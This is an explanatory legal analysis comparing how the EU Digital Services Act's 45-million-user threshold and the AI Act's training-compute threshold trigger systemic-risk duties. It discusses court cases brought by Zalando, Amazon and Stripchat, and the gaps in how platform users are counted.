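# User reach and model capability as triggers for systemic-risk designation in EU law

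## The two laws and what they mean by systemic risk

Two European Union laws put extra duties on some technology companies because their products could harm society on a large scale, a danger that EU legislation calls systemic risk. Each law uses a numerical threshold to identify these companies. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU qualifies for designation, a decision by the European Commission, the EU's executive, to place that service under the extra duties. Under the AI Act, the threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to train an AI model. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has capabilities that rank with those of the most advanced models, and its provider takes on extra duties unless it can persuade the Commission otherwise.

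A company reaches the threshold of 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population, by attracting people. It reaches the threshold of 10^25 training operations by spending on computers. A machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would need about four months to do that many. A model can therefore pass its threshold before anyone in Europe has used it, while a platform with 50 million users may run on ordinary software.

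### Platforms, search engines, systems and models

The DSA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, governs intermediary services, which transmit, temporarily store or host information that other people supply. It protects providers, on certain conditions, from liability for their users' illegal material, and it sets duties of care that get heavier from one category of service to the next. It applies to any company that offers such a service to people in the EU, including one based in California.

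The Council of the EU's text of the law defines an online platform as a hosting service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public. Instagram, Booking.com, Wikipedia and Amazon's store all fit this definition. A minor feature that depends on another service does not, so reader comments under a newspaper's articles would usually fall outside it. Private messaging also falls outside it, because the messages do not go to the public. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives the example of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service.

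An online search engine lets people enter a query on any subject and search, in principle, all websites. The definition covers results "in any format", so a page of links qualifies and generated prose can too.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is closer to product safety law. A 2026 law, the AI Omnibus, amended parts of it. Much of the Act concerns AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Examples include chatbots and programs that sort job applications. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk for such systems, from banned practices like social scoring down to uses with little or no risk. These levels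 are separate from systemic risk, which in the AI Act concerns the general-purpose models that such systems are built on. The job-application program, for example, is "high-risk" because of what an employer uses it for.

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. Most people use these models only through such products. ChatGPT, for example, is a website and a set of apps in which OpenAI combines its models with an interface and a web search function. It is an AI system that runs on general-purpose models under the AI Act and a search engine under the DSA, at least when it searches the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine cite 159.1 million EU users for the search function and point out that people can also chat with ChatGPT without triggering a web search. Because it combines the two functions,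 the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service".

Because a service is distinct from its models, OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT without losing its user base. Other companies can also build the same model into their own products, whose customers are not counted in ChatGPT's figures. A provider cannot avoid its model duties by selling the model only as part of a finished product. Under a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's articles) on the site artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts that system on the market has also put the model on the market. The recital exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

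### Two accounts of systemic risk

The DSA never defines the term. Article 34 obliges the provider of a very large platform or search engine to assess any systemic risks in the EU that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service, and it names four categories that every assessment must include:

- the spread of illegal content, which the recitals illustrate with child sexual abuse material, counterfeit goods and illegally traded animals;
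- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being, including the effects of interfaces that encourage addictive behaviour.

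The risk may come from the company's own choices, such as how its recommender system ranks posts or how it sells advertising, or from other people abusing the service through fake accounts and bots. Legal content can also pose a systemic risk. Disinformation often breaks no law, yet *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* reports a strong consensus that it is among the key systemic risks. The paper also describes the risk categories as broad and ambiguous. Providers have to consider how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. The recitals suggest considering, for example, how many people it could affect and how hard it would be to undo.

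The DSA puts these duties only on the largest services. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators who help to supervise the DSA, describes these services in its *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) as the platforms with the widest reach "and therefore" the most potential for impact on their users. The case for counting users depends on this inference from reach to potential impact.

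The AI Act does define systemic risk, in Article 3(65), as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society in general. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", through the businesses that build on a model and the customers they serve.

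The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, mentions systemic risks such as lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, unintended loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and disinformation resemble the risks covered by Article 34 of the DSA. Weapons development and loss of control seem to fit that article less naturally, though it could be argued that they fall under public security.

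The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF) at the European University Institute contrasts the DSA, which leaves systemic risk undefined, with the AI Act, which defines it in "precise technical terms". Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, finds much less difference. The DSA's list is open-ended, since Article 34 only names risks that an assessment must include. The AI Act's list looks closed, but it ends with "society as a whole", and it is hard to think of a large harm that those words would exclude. Palumbo's reading fits the text better, because the AI Act's definition is fairly technical about capabilities but as broad about harms as anything in the DSA.

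Palumbo does find a significant difference in how risks spread. A platform's risk comes from its position between very large numbers of people, while a model's risk can come from its capabilities and spread through other companies' products. A provider with few customers may therefore still create a systemic risk. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes reach, but it is harder to say whether reach could ever bring a model under the extra duties without high capability.

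Palumbo also identifies a gap in both laws. "Systemic" could mean that a risk arises from a large technical system, or that it threatens a social one, such as elections or the flow of news. Palumbo takes it to mean both, and adds that researchers have no unified theory of how digital products damage social systems. If so, nobody can measure systemic risk directly, which may be partly why both laws use things people can count instead.

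### What the extra duties are

Under the DSA, a very large platform or search engine must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, take reasonable measures against them, pay for a yearly independent audit, and give data to regulators and vetted outside researchers. Under the AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model (in full, a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk") must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Like every provider of a general-purpose model, it must also have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Unlike the DSA, Article 55 of the AI Act, which contains the duties specific to systemic-risk models, requires neither an independent audit nor data access for researchers.

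### Presumptions, rebuttals and delegated acts

A presumption treats one fact as established once somebody has shown another. If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, the law treats the model as having high-impact capabilities, even if nobody has tested it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, this is because training compute was, when the Act entered into force, one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities.

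Approximations are sometimes wrong, so the AI Act allows a rebuttal, in which the provider gives a substantiated argument that the presumption should not hold for its model. The developer in the example might submit test results showing that the training run went badly and that the model trails far behind the leading ones. The burden is on the developer, and the Commission decides whether the argument is good enough.

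Under the DSA, reaching 45 million users is itself the condition for designation. The figure is not a presumption, because the Commission does not have to infer anything further about the service from it.

A delegated act lets the Commission supplement or amend parts of a law without the need for a new law. If the EU's population changes by at least 5 percent from its 2020 level, the Commission must use one to reset the DSA's threshold to 10 percent of the new population. A fall from 450 million people to 420 million would lower the threshold to 42 million. The European Parliament and the Council, which pass EU laws together, would have three months to object (six, if either asks for an extension), and an objection from either would stop the change. The Commission can also adapt the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act, as its FAQ confirms. Recital 111 links such changes to improvements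 in algorithms and hardware. Computing changes faster than population, so the compute threshold will probably need adjusting more often.

### From the first designations to enforcement against model providers

The DSA entered into force on 16 November 2022, and platforms had to publish their user numbers by 17 February 2023. The European Commission used those numbers to make its first designations on 25 April 2023. Its press release, *Digital Services Act* (2023), names 17 platforms (including Facebook, TikTok and Zalando) and two search engines (Google Search and Bing). Each company had four months to comply.

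On 31 August 2026 the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had added ChatGPT to its list of designated services as a search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as platforms, after all three declared at least 45 million monthly users. They have until January 2027 to comply. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), puts the new total at 28 services.

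The AI Act dates from June 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when its powers over model providers took effect. It exercises those powers through its AI Office. The AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act, most notably the rules on high-risk AI systems, which now begin to apply on 2 December 2027.

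| | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit** | One online platform or search engine | One general-purpose AI model |
| **Measure** | Average monthly active recipients in the EU, over six months | Training compute, as an approximation for capability |
| **Number** | 45 million or more | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| **Who reports** | The provider, which publishes its figure at least every six months | The provider, which notifies the Commission |
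| **Who decides** | The Commission, by designation | The law presumes high-impact capabilities; the Commission rules on any rebuttal and can also designate models itself |

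## Active recipients: what the 45-million threshold counts

The DSA's threshold of 45 million users is a tenth of the EU's 2020 population of about 447 million, rounded to the nearest million. The legislators explained in recital 76 that a service's systemic risks may have a disproportionate impact in the EU once its users make up a significant share of the population. They took a tenth to be a significant share and called 45 million an "operational threshold".

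The 45-million threshold seems rightly described as "operational". The legislators wanted the heaviest duties to fall on services that reach a large part of society, and such a rule needs a number, but they did not claim that a platform becomes dangerous at 45 million users. When the Commission proposed the law in December 2020, it argued that very large platforms had acquired a central role in public debate and trade because of their reach. Revenue and profit do not affect whether a platform meets the threshold. Wikipedia, run by the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation, is a very large platform with 151.1 million monthly users, according to the European Commission's list of designated services.

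Article 33(2) obliges the Commission to reset the threshold if the EU's population changes by 5 percent from its 2020 level, which would mean a fall to about 425 million people or a rise to about 470 million. The population is still roughly 450 million, so a reset is some way off. From then on, the Commission would measure changes from the population in the year of the reset. It cannot use this power to adjust the threshold to reflect changes in the risk platforms pose.

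### Exposure is enough

The DSA calls the users it counts "active recipients". Under Article 3(p), reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, a person can become an active recipient of an online platform either by asking it to host information, such as a video or a sale listing, or by being exposed to information that it hosts and disseminates through its interface. Article 3(q) sets a narrower test for search engines, under which an active recipient must have submitted a query and seen information that the search engine has indexed. Appearing in the results therefore does not make a website's owner an active recipient.

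Exposure is an easy test to meet, since Recital 77 describes it as viewing or listening and states that engagement is not limited to clicking, commenting, sharing or buying. A person who watches one video without signing in counts as much as one who posts every day. This fits the purpose of the threshold, because people can come across a scam or a false rumour about an election without an account. It also makes counting harder, because companies generally know much more about their account holders than about people who visit without signing in.

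Providers publish an average of their monthly figures over six months, so somebody who uses a service in only one of those months adds a sixth of a person to the average. If 12 million people visit a travel site in July and in no other month of the period, they add 2 million to its average.

Under Recital 77, a person who reaches a service through both its website and its app, or through different web addresses, should count once "where possible". The recital also allows, but does not require, providers to leave out bots and scrapers (programs that copy content automatically) if they can do so without further tracking or processing of personal data. The DSA does not require providers to track individuals in order to count them.

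These rules are in tension. A company usually needs a login or some form of tracking to know that a visitor on a phone and a later visitor on a laptop are the same person. Without either, it will tend to count that person twice. The Commission's list gives YouTube 416.6 million monthly users, equivalent to more than nine-tenths of the EU population, and the figure probably includes many people more than once. YouTube would pass the threshold even if four-fifths of its count were duplicates, but a service with 46 million users could fall below it by removing just over one million.

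Recital 77 excludes "incidental use" through other services, such as search engines that link to a platform's content. Somebody who sees a Pinterest picture among Google's image results and never opens Pinterest is a user of Google Search only. It is less clear whether to count a person who follows a link to a platform by mistake and leaves at once. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Commission answered this question in its 2023 guidance for providers by citing the exclusion for incidental use. This answer might imply that accidental visits do not count, although the exclusion concerns people who see a platform's content through another service, and an accidental visitor has opened the platform itself.

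The General Court, the EU's lower court, considered whether short visits count in a case about the adult site Stripchat. Its owner counted 31.8 million users after removing "bounce" visits, in which a person leaves almost immediately, while the Commission counted about 62 million. Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA* reports that the court accepted the Commission's method in October 2026. Providers therefore cannot assume that short visits are excluded from the count.

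### Businesses count like anyone else

A recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman includes business users, consumers and other users among the "recipients of the service". The European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the 2023 guidance likewise lists consumers, business users and traders. A shop that sells through a marketplace is an active recipient because it asks the marketplace to host its listings, and it counts once, as a shopper does. A marketplace with 44.9 million shoppers and 200,000 separate sellers would have 45.1 million active recipients and pass the threshold because of its sellers.

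The DSA has no separate test for business users, whereas Annex XIII of the AI Act mentions 10,000 registered business users. Consumers vastly outnumber businesses on most platforms, so the DSA's count consists mostly of consumers. A service that a few hundred thousand companies depended on but few consumers visited would remain far below the 45-million threshold.

### *Zalando v Commission*

The definition is hard to apply when only part of a website is an online platform. Zalando, a Berlin fashion retailer, sells its own stock and lets outside sellers offer goods on its site through a Partner Programme. In early 2023, according to Courthouse News, it reported that around 83.3 million people used the site each month but insisted that far fewer should count under the DSA. The Commission designated Zalando in April 2023 based on the full figure, and Zalando asked the General Court to annul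 the decision. A German e-commerce association intervened in support of Zalando, as eucrim's *Case T-348/23* records, while the European Parliament and the Council supported the Commission.

The court dismissed the action on 3 September 2025. In its view, the Partner Programme is an online platform because Zalando stores and disseminates information from outside sellers (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation*, 2025). Zalando checks the sellers' descriptions and pictures and sometimes changes them, but the information still comes at least partly from the sellers. When Zalando sells its own products, it supplies the information itself, so it is not hosting anything for anyone else. The court therefore agreed with Zalando that, in principle, a shopper who saw only Zalando's own products was not an active recipient.

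The dispute was about how many of the 83.3 million had seen information from a partner, even if only a product's name or photograph. Zalando estimated around 30 million, based on the value of sales made under the Partner Programme. The court rejected this approach. According to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission*, the count had to include everyone who saw partners' information on the site, whether or not they bought anything.

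The sales-based estimate is flawed because it measures spending rather than people. Suppose every shopper on a site spends 64 euros on the retailer's own goods and 36 euros on partners' goods. Partners then account for 36 percent of sales, but all the shoppers have seen partners' products. Zalando's estimate was also about 36 percent of its total.

A rough calculation suggests how far off such an estimate could be. Assume that 36 percent of the products on display came from partners and that shoppers came across products at random. If each person looked at one product in a month, 36 percent of them, or 30 million people, would see a partner's product. If each looked at two, 59 percent (1 − 0.64²), or about 49 million, would see at least one, which is enough for designation. With five products each, the share is 89 percent, or about 74 million. Real shoppers do not browse at random, and some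 look only at brands that Zalando sells itself. Even so, 30 million looks like the result if each person viewed a single item and left, and the true figure was probably much closer to 83 million.

The court held that the Commission could treat all of Zalando's users as exposed to partners' information, because Zalando could not separate those who had seen it from those who had not. The court made no estimate of its own. Some products were available both from Zalando and from a partner, and the site showed each on one page, with the same text and images whoever the seller was. Shoppers learned the seller's identity only after choosing a size or another specification.

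This ruling allows a presumption into the count that the Commission compares with the 45-million threshold, although the threshold itself is not a presumption. *Presumption of exposure to third-party content*, by the law firm Gouache, describes the ruling in these terms. In practice, the ruling determines whom missing data counts against. There is a good argument for counting it against the company, which designs the website and is the only party that can record what people see on it. If missing data lowered the count, companies would have a reason not to collect data.

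In Zalando's favour, the DSA does not require providers to track individuals, so it seems hard to hold the lack of tracking data against the company. The strength of this objection depends on what Zalando could have done without tracking individuals. It could perhaps have recorded, for each session, whether a partner's product appeared on the screen. That would separate visits with partner products from those without them well enough, but counting people would still require some way to recognise repeat visitors.

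Zalando also complained of unequal treatment. Its chief executive, Robert Gentz, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that the Commission had designated Zalando based on visitors and other companies based on users, according to Pinsent Masons. The definition of an active recipient does not support this complaint, because it includes visitors who see hosted information. If other companies left such visitors out, their figures were too low.

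The General Court rejected the arguments based on equal treatment, legal certainty and proportionality. It emphasised that a marketplace with at least 45 million active recipients can help sellers market dangerous or illegal products to a significant part of the EU's population. *Classification as VLOP* reports, however, that Zalando told heise online its curated model posed no systemic risk.

### The appeal

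Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) summarises the six grounds of appeal. Zalando argues that it is not an online platform and that the General Court misapplied the rules on hosting, wrongly presumed exposure, reversed the burden of proof, breached Zalando's rights of defence and undermined legal certainty.

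The appeal was still pending on 18 October 2026, when the legal scholar Steve Peers updated *Digital Services Act: summary and links* (2026). Amazon had also lost its own challenge, and its appeal was pending too.

An appeal can only concern points of law, so the Court of Justice will not recount Zalando's shoppers, but it can decide whether the Commission may assume exposure to the hosted part of a mixed service when data are missing. If the Commission may not, it will need evidence of how many people saw that part, which the company will usually hold. If the Court accepted the argument that Zalando is not a platform at all, there would be no active recipients to count.

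### WhatsApp, LinkedIn and Zalando's newer figures

As with Zalando, only part of WhatsApp is an online platform, but the resulting count was very different. WhatsApp's private messaging falls outside the definition, like Snapchat's, while Channels, which lets organisations and individuals broadcast posts to followers, falls inside it. PYMNTS reports that Channels averaged 51.7 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2025, and the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 on the basis of that figure, which excludes people who use WhatsApp only to message friends.

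The difference lies mostly in how the two products work. Channels has its own place in the app, so the company can see who opens it. Zalando mixed its partners' products with its own, sometimes on the same page. Two companies with the same number of users exposed to hosted content could therefore have very different counts if only one keeps that content in a separate section. A company that expects to approach 45 million has some reason to separate hosted content on its website, or at least to record who sees what.

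The Commission's list gives two figures for LinkedIn: 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out site visits. People who read a LinkedIn page without logging in are active recipients, so the logged-in figure alone is too low. But one person can make several visits. If each logged-out visitor came five times a month, the 132.5 million visits would come from 26.5 million people, some of whom would be members who had not logged in on that device.

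LinkedIn could have anywhere from 45.2 million active recipients, if members made all of the logged-out visits, to 177.7 million, if every visit came from a different person who never logged in. The whole range is above the threshold, so the uncertainty does not affect the designation. If the logged-in figure fell to 44 million, LinkedIn's status would depend on how many people visited without ever logging in.

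Zalando now also has two figures on the list, 74.5 million for retail and 26.8 million for third-party content. It remains designated even though the second figure is well below 45 million. According to the notes to the list, providers supply these figures and the Commission has not endorsed their methods. The smaller figure is 36 percent of the larger, almost the same proportion as in 2023. Zalando may therefore still be using its sales to derive one figure from the other, an approach the General Court rejected, but the list does not describe the method. If Zalando has instead begun to record who sees partners' products, the smaller figure would deserve much more weight.

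### The missing counting method

The Commission could settle many of these questions. Article 33(3) allows it to adopt a delegated act setting out a method for calculating active recipients, taking account of changes in markets and technology (legalblog.ie, *Large Platforms & Engines*). It had not done so by March 2025 (Euronews, 2025). In February 2026, Brandstätter and Bertuzzi reported for MLex that the Commission had given the work lower priority (*EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*). The Commission's list of designated services, updated on 6 November 2026, still relies mainly on figures that providers calculated using their own methods.

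After losing in the General Court, Zalando said that the lack of a common method makes the law's application inconsistent. The companies on the list do report different things, from logged-in accounts to site visits, so readers cannot safely compare their figures. But the lack of a common method does not necessarily make a designation unlawful. The General Court rejected Zalando's argument from legal certainty. Stripchat's owner also lost, and InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) reports that it too had raised legal certainty, along with equal treatment.

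The same court was stricter about the annual fee that very large platforms and search engines pay the Commission for their supervision. The amount depends on their number of active recipients. The General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) describes how the Commission set the fees for 2023, using a common method and data from Sensor Tower and Similarweb, two companies that estimate app and website traffic.

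Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and on 10 September 2025 the court annulled the decisions setting them. According to the Court of Justice's press release, the counting method was an essential element of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act instead of putting it in an annex to each decision. The court kept the fees in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to adopt a method properly.

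The two lines of cases are compatible. The DSA requires the Commission to set the method for fees by delegated act, while Article 33(3) provides only that it "may" do so for designation. Designation also needs less precision. The Commission has to know only whether a service has reached 45 million users, so an error of 10 million makes no difference for a platform with 100 million. Fees depend on the number itself, and because the Commission divides its costs among the services, an error in one company's count can affect what the others pay.

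In *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, Marie-José Garot of IE University argues that the court's reading of the term in these cases should oblige the Commission to set a single method for the figures that providers publish, for designation, and for fees. The judgments do not impose that obligation for designation, but the case for a single method is strong, since the DSA uses the same term each time and it would be odd for a platform to have 50 million active recipients for one purpose and 40 million for another.

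A common counting method would matter most to services near the threshold. The Commission lists the adult site XNXX at 45 million users, just enough to meet the threshold, and the gaming platform Roblox at 46.6 million. If the method removed 5 percent of each count as duplicates, both would fall below 45 million.

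## How the Commission designates a very large platform, and what a company can contest

Designation starts from each company's own count of its users because there is no common counting method. Article 24(2) of the DSA requires platforms and search engines to publish this count at least every six months. Small companies (broadly, those with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of up to 10 million euros) do not have to publish it but must supply it if a regulator asks.

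Under Article 24(3) of the DSA, the Commission or the Digital Services Coordinator can demand an up-to-date user count, an explanation of the calculation and the data behind it. The coordinator is the national authority that supervises the DSA in the country where the company has its EU base. If this material gives the coordinator reason to think that a service has reached 45 million users, the coordinator must tell the Commission.

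### From the count to the decision

Article 33(4) lets the Commission base a designation on the user figure a company publishes, information the company supplied at a regulator's request, or any other information available to the Commission. The last option matters most when a company publishes a low figure or none. Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Commission can still designate a company that fails to publish its figure or answer a request.

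If the Commission relies on anything other than the published figure, it must give the company ten working days to respond to its preliminary findings, which is short for a dispute about data, especially if the company has to check an outside firm's estimates. The Commission must take due account of any response, but it can proceed if the company doesn't send one (text on legalblog.ie).

Amazon's designation shows the procedure at its simplest. According to the *Judgment of the General Court* (2025), Amazon announced on 17 February 2023 that its store had more than 45 million active recipients. Five days later the Commission sent Amazon its preliminary findings and informed Luxembourg, where Amazon has its EU base. Luxembourg did not object. Amazon replied on 15 March without disputing that it met the requirements, and the Commission designated the store on 25 April. The ten-day rule did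 not strictly apply because the Commission was using Amazon's own published figure, but the Commission heard the company anyway.

Under Article 33(6), the extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. Going to court does not postpone them. Amazon won a temporary delay of its duty to publish a database of its advertisements, but Peers reports that the Court of Justice overturned the delay on appeal and that Pornhub and XVideos failed to get similar relief.

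### What "shall" leaves to the Commission

Article 33(4) provides that the Commission "shall" designate a service that has reached the threshold. The General Court reads Article 33(1) as specifying which platforms "must be designated". The Commission therefore cannot exempt Wikipedia for being run by a charity, or a marketplace for having a good safety record.

The Commission has more freedom in the steps before that point. It has to decide what the service is and which part of it counts, a question that arose with Zalando's partner sales, WhatsApp's Channels and ChatGPT's search function. It also has to decide whether to accept the company's user count and, if not, what figure to use instead. Courts can review these judgments.

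The Commission can also choose when to act, because Article 33 sets no deadline for a designation. It designated Amazon 67 days after the publication of the company's user figure, and WhatsApp almost seven months after the end of the period its figure covered. The Commission may have needed the time to work out how WhatsApp's Channels feature fitted the definition of a platform. But delay benefits a company, because it has no duty to begin a yearly risk assessment or pay for an audit until the Commission has designated it.

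A company can contest a designation by arguing that its service is not an online platform or search engine, or that fewer than 45 million people use the part that is. It can also challenge the procedure. The subject headings that InfoEUROPA reproduces from the Stripchat judgment include the right to be heard, the duty to give reasons and the principle of good administration. A company that accepts the count and the classification cannot avoid designation by proving that its service is low-risk. The AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the market power of large platforms, both let companies rebut a presumption, but the DSA has no equivalent.

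After designation, a very large platform has to tailor its countermeasures to the risks it finds, so a service that finds few risks has less to fix. Its other duties, such as the yearly risk assessment and audit, apply regardless of how much risk it finds.

### *Amazon EU v Commission*

Amazon's case tested whether a law may impose such duties based on a number alone. Amazon could hardly dispute a user count it had published itself, so it challenged the law. EU procedure allows this through a plea of illegality, in which a company challenging a decision addressed to it argues that the general rule behind the decision is unlawful. If the court agrees, it annuls the decision. Amazon argued that Article 33(1), by covering marketplaces, infringed five rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The General Court dismissed the action on 19 November 2025.

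Amazon's main claim concerned the freedom to conduct a business. The court agreed that the DSA interferes with this freedom, because its duties can be expensive, affect how a company organises its work and require complex technical changes. But the court applied a lenient test to decide whether the interference was justified, because the EU legislature has broad discretion over political, economic and social choices. Amazon had to show that the measure was "manifestly inappropriate", not just that a better rule was available.

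The company argued that marketplaces pose no systemic risk. Banks do, it said, because they are connected and one failure can cause others, whereas marketplaces do not depend on one another and do not form a system. The court replied that the DSA instead aims to reduce dangers to society at large that could reach much of the EU's population, and that an independent marketplace can create such dangers.

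Amazon also argued that a marketplace is an unlikely source of political disinformation or threats to public health because its advertisements and customer comments are mostly about products. The court pointed to Amazon's own terms for advertisers, which ban political campaigning, religious advocacy, discriminatory content and pictures of children cycling without helmets. Amazon would not need these rules if nobody could use its store to spread such material. This is a fair answer to the claim that marketplaces pose no such risk, but it does not show that the risk is large. The court did not need to find that it was, and held only that the legislature had made no manifest error in thinking that marketplaces with 45 million users may give rise to systemic risks.

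On proportionality, Amazon argued that the legislature could have chosen less restrictive rules by leaving marketplaces out, using "qualitative" criteria, or adopting a rebuttable presumption as in the DMA. The Commission had rejected qualitative criteria before proposing the DSA because case-by-case assessment would create legal uncertainty and make the process longer and more expensive. Amazon replied that so few platforms are involved that the extra work would be manageable. This argument has some merit, since the Commission supervises only 28 services. But Amazon did not deny that the process would take longer and cost more, and the court found that enough to reject its argument. A company with good lawyers could probably prolong such an assessment for years, and its users would lack the law's extra protection in the meantime.

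Amazon and the e-commerce association that supported it also objected to the cost of changing complex computer systems, but did not estimate it. The court added that consumer protection can justify even significant economic harm to some companies.

### Equal treatment and the clean record

Amazon's claim of unequal treatment came closer to challenging the threshold itself. EU law forbids treating comparable cases differently, or different cases alike, without an objective reason. Amazon said the DSA did both, because it put large marketplaces under the same duties as social networks while exempting smaller marketplaces and ordinary online retailers from them.

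The court had already found that marketplaces can pose many of the listed risks, so it did not consider it arbitrary to group them with social networks. Retailers differ because they publish their own information. Amazon's store had several million sellers, according to its economic study, and a platform does not necessarily know everything its sellers post. The DSA therefore exempts platforms from liability for illegal content they do not know about. A retailer does not need this exemption for its own listings. A large marketplace can thus help spread illegal content without knowing it and without being liable.

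Amazon's best argument was that dangerous and counterfeit goods turn up mainly on small marketplaces, which have less of a reputation to protect, so a rule that burdens only large ones is backwards. The General Court answered that marketplaces with at least 45 million users may still expose a great many people to illegal content in future, even if their checks have been effective until now.

Amazon and the court could both be right, because Amazon was talking about the risk to each customer and the court about the number of people exposed. Suppose that 2 percent of a small marketplace's 5 million customers come across a dangerous product in a year, compared with 0.2 percent of a large marketplace's 180 million. The small marketplace is ten times as risky for each customer, but it exposes 100,000 people, while the large one exposes 360,000. If systemic risk means harm to a significant part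 of the population, the number of people exposed is the relevant measure.

Under the court's reasoning, even a company whose checks work cannot avoid designation by pointing to its good record, because a good record does not guarantee future performance. That is true of every company, so no record could be good enough. This seems to be a correct reading of the DSA, but it also means that the public cannot infer from designation how safely a company runs its service.

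Amazon also asked why a platform that dominates a single country should escape designation. The court replied that such a platform, if it has fewer than 45 million users, is less likely to create risks at EU level, and that the EU has its own democratic process. This offers small countries little reassurance. A site that every adult in Estonia used daily could badly distort an Estonian election without coming near the threshold. Only Germany, France, Italy and Spain have enough inhabitants for a purely national service to reach it.

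The court rejected Amazon's remaining claims more briefly. It held that administrative burdens do not deprive Amazon of its property. The duty to offer recommendations without profiling limits Amazon's commercial expression, but only for customers who choose that option. The advertising database and researchers' access to data reveal confidential information, but within limits that the court considered proportionate. The court noted that, by Amazon's own account, advertising brings in 7 percent of its revenue.

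### What the judgment settled about "systemic"

Scholars disagree about how far the court went in defining "systemic" risk. Palumbo's *What makes a risk "systemic"?* calls the judgment the first substantial guidance on the term. On Palumbo's reading, a risk is systemic because of its scale and impact, not because it arises within a connected system. Lawyers had often borrowed the idea of connection from financial regulation, but Palumbo thinks the court has now rejected it as a deciding factor. Connections between platforms would matter only to the extent that they make a harm larger.

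Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, accepts that a risk need not spread from company to company to be systemic, but thinks Palumbo overstates the difference from systemic risk in finance. Stanescu's working paper, which Palumbo had criticised, compared platform and financial regulation as styles of supervision. Both identify firms whose size makes them dangerous, impose duties before any harm occurs, and rely on courts that defer to the legislature on complex predictions, and all three features appear in the *Amazon* judgment.

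The court rejected an argument about what makes a risk systemic, but did not discuss whether the DSA resembles banking supervision in other ways. Stanescu's comparison still stands, mostly because it concerns a question that Amazon had not raised, but it would not help a company avoid designation.

Palumbo and Stanescu also disagree about whether Article 34's list of risks is complete. Palumbo infers that it probably is, saying that the General Court refers only to the listed risks and does not use the word "include". Stanescu answers that the court discussed those risks because they were the ones at issue, and never ruled on the point. The text of the judgment favours Stanescu, because as the court goes through the list, it writes in three consecutive paragraphs that systemic risks "include" the ones it describes. The answer could affect what a platform has to assess each year, but not whether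 it is designated.

### The appeals

Amazon and the Commission have both appealed. MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission, although it won, believes the judges should not have heard Amazon's main argument, a plea of illegality.

In the General Court, the Commission accepted that a company may challenge the threshold in this way. But it argued that Amazon was really attacking the duties in Articles 34 to 43, which are not the legal basis for a designation. The court disagreed because Article 33(1) subjects a platform to those duties. If the Court of Justice sides with the Commission, a company that admits to 45 million users will have few grounds for contesting its designation. It would probably have to wait and challenge a particular duty when the Commission enforced it.

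Amazon's appeal, like Zalando's, is limited to points of law, so the company cannot ask the court to reassess how risky its store is. Both appeals were pending in October 2026, according to Peers.

### Companies that count too low

Companies that publish their own user numbers have a reason to prefer low ones, but this incentive is weak for most very large platforms, because no plausible method would bring YouTube or Google Search below 45 million. Pornhub is the only one of the 28 designated services on the European Commission's list whose user figure the Commission determined itself. Booking.com reports only "above 45" million, and the Commission reserves the right, in a note to the list, to take enforcement action over the company's reporting.

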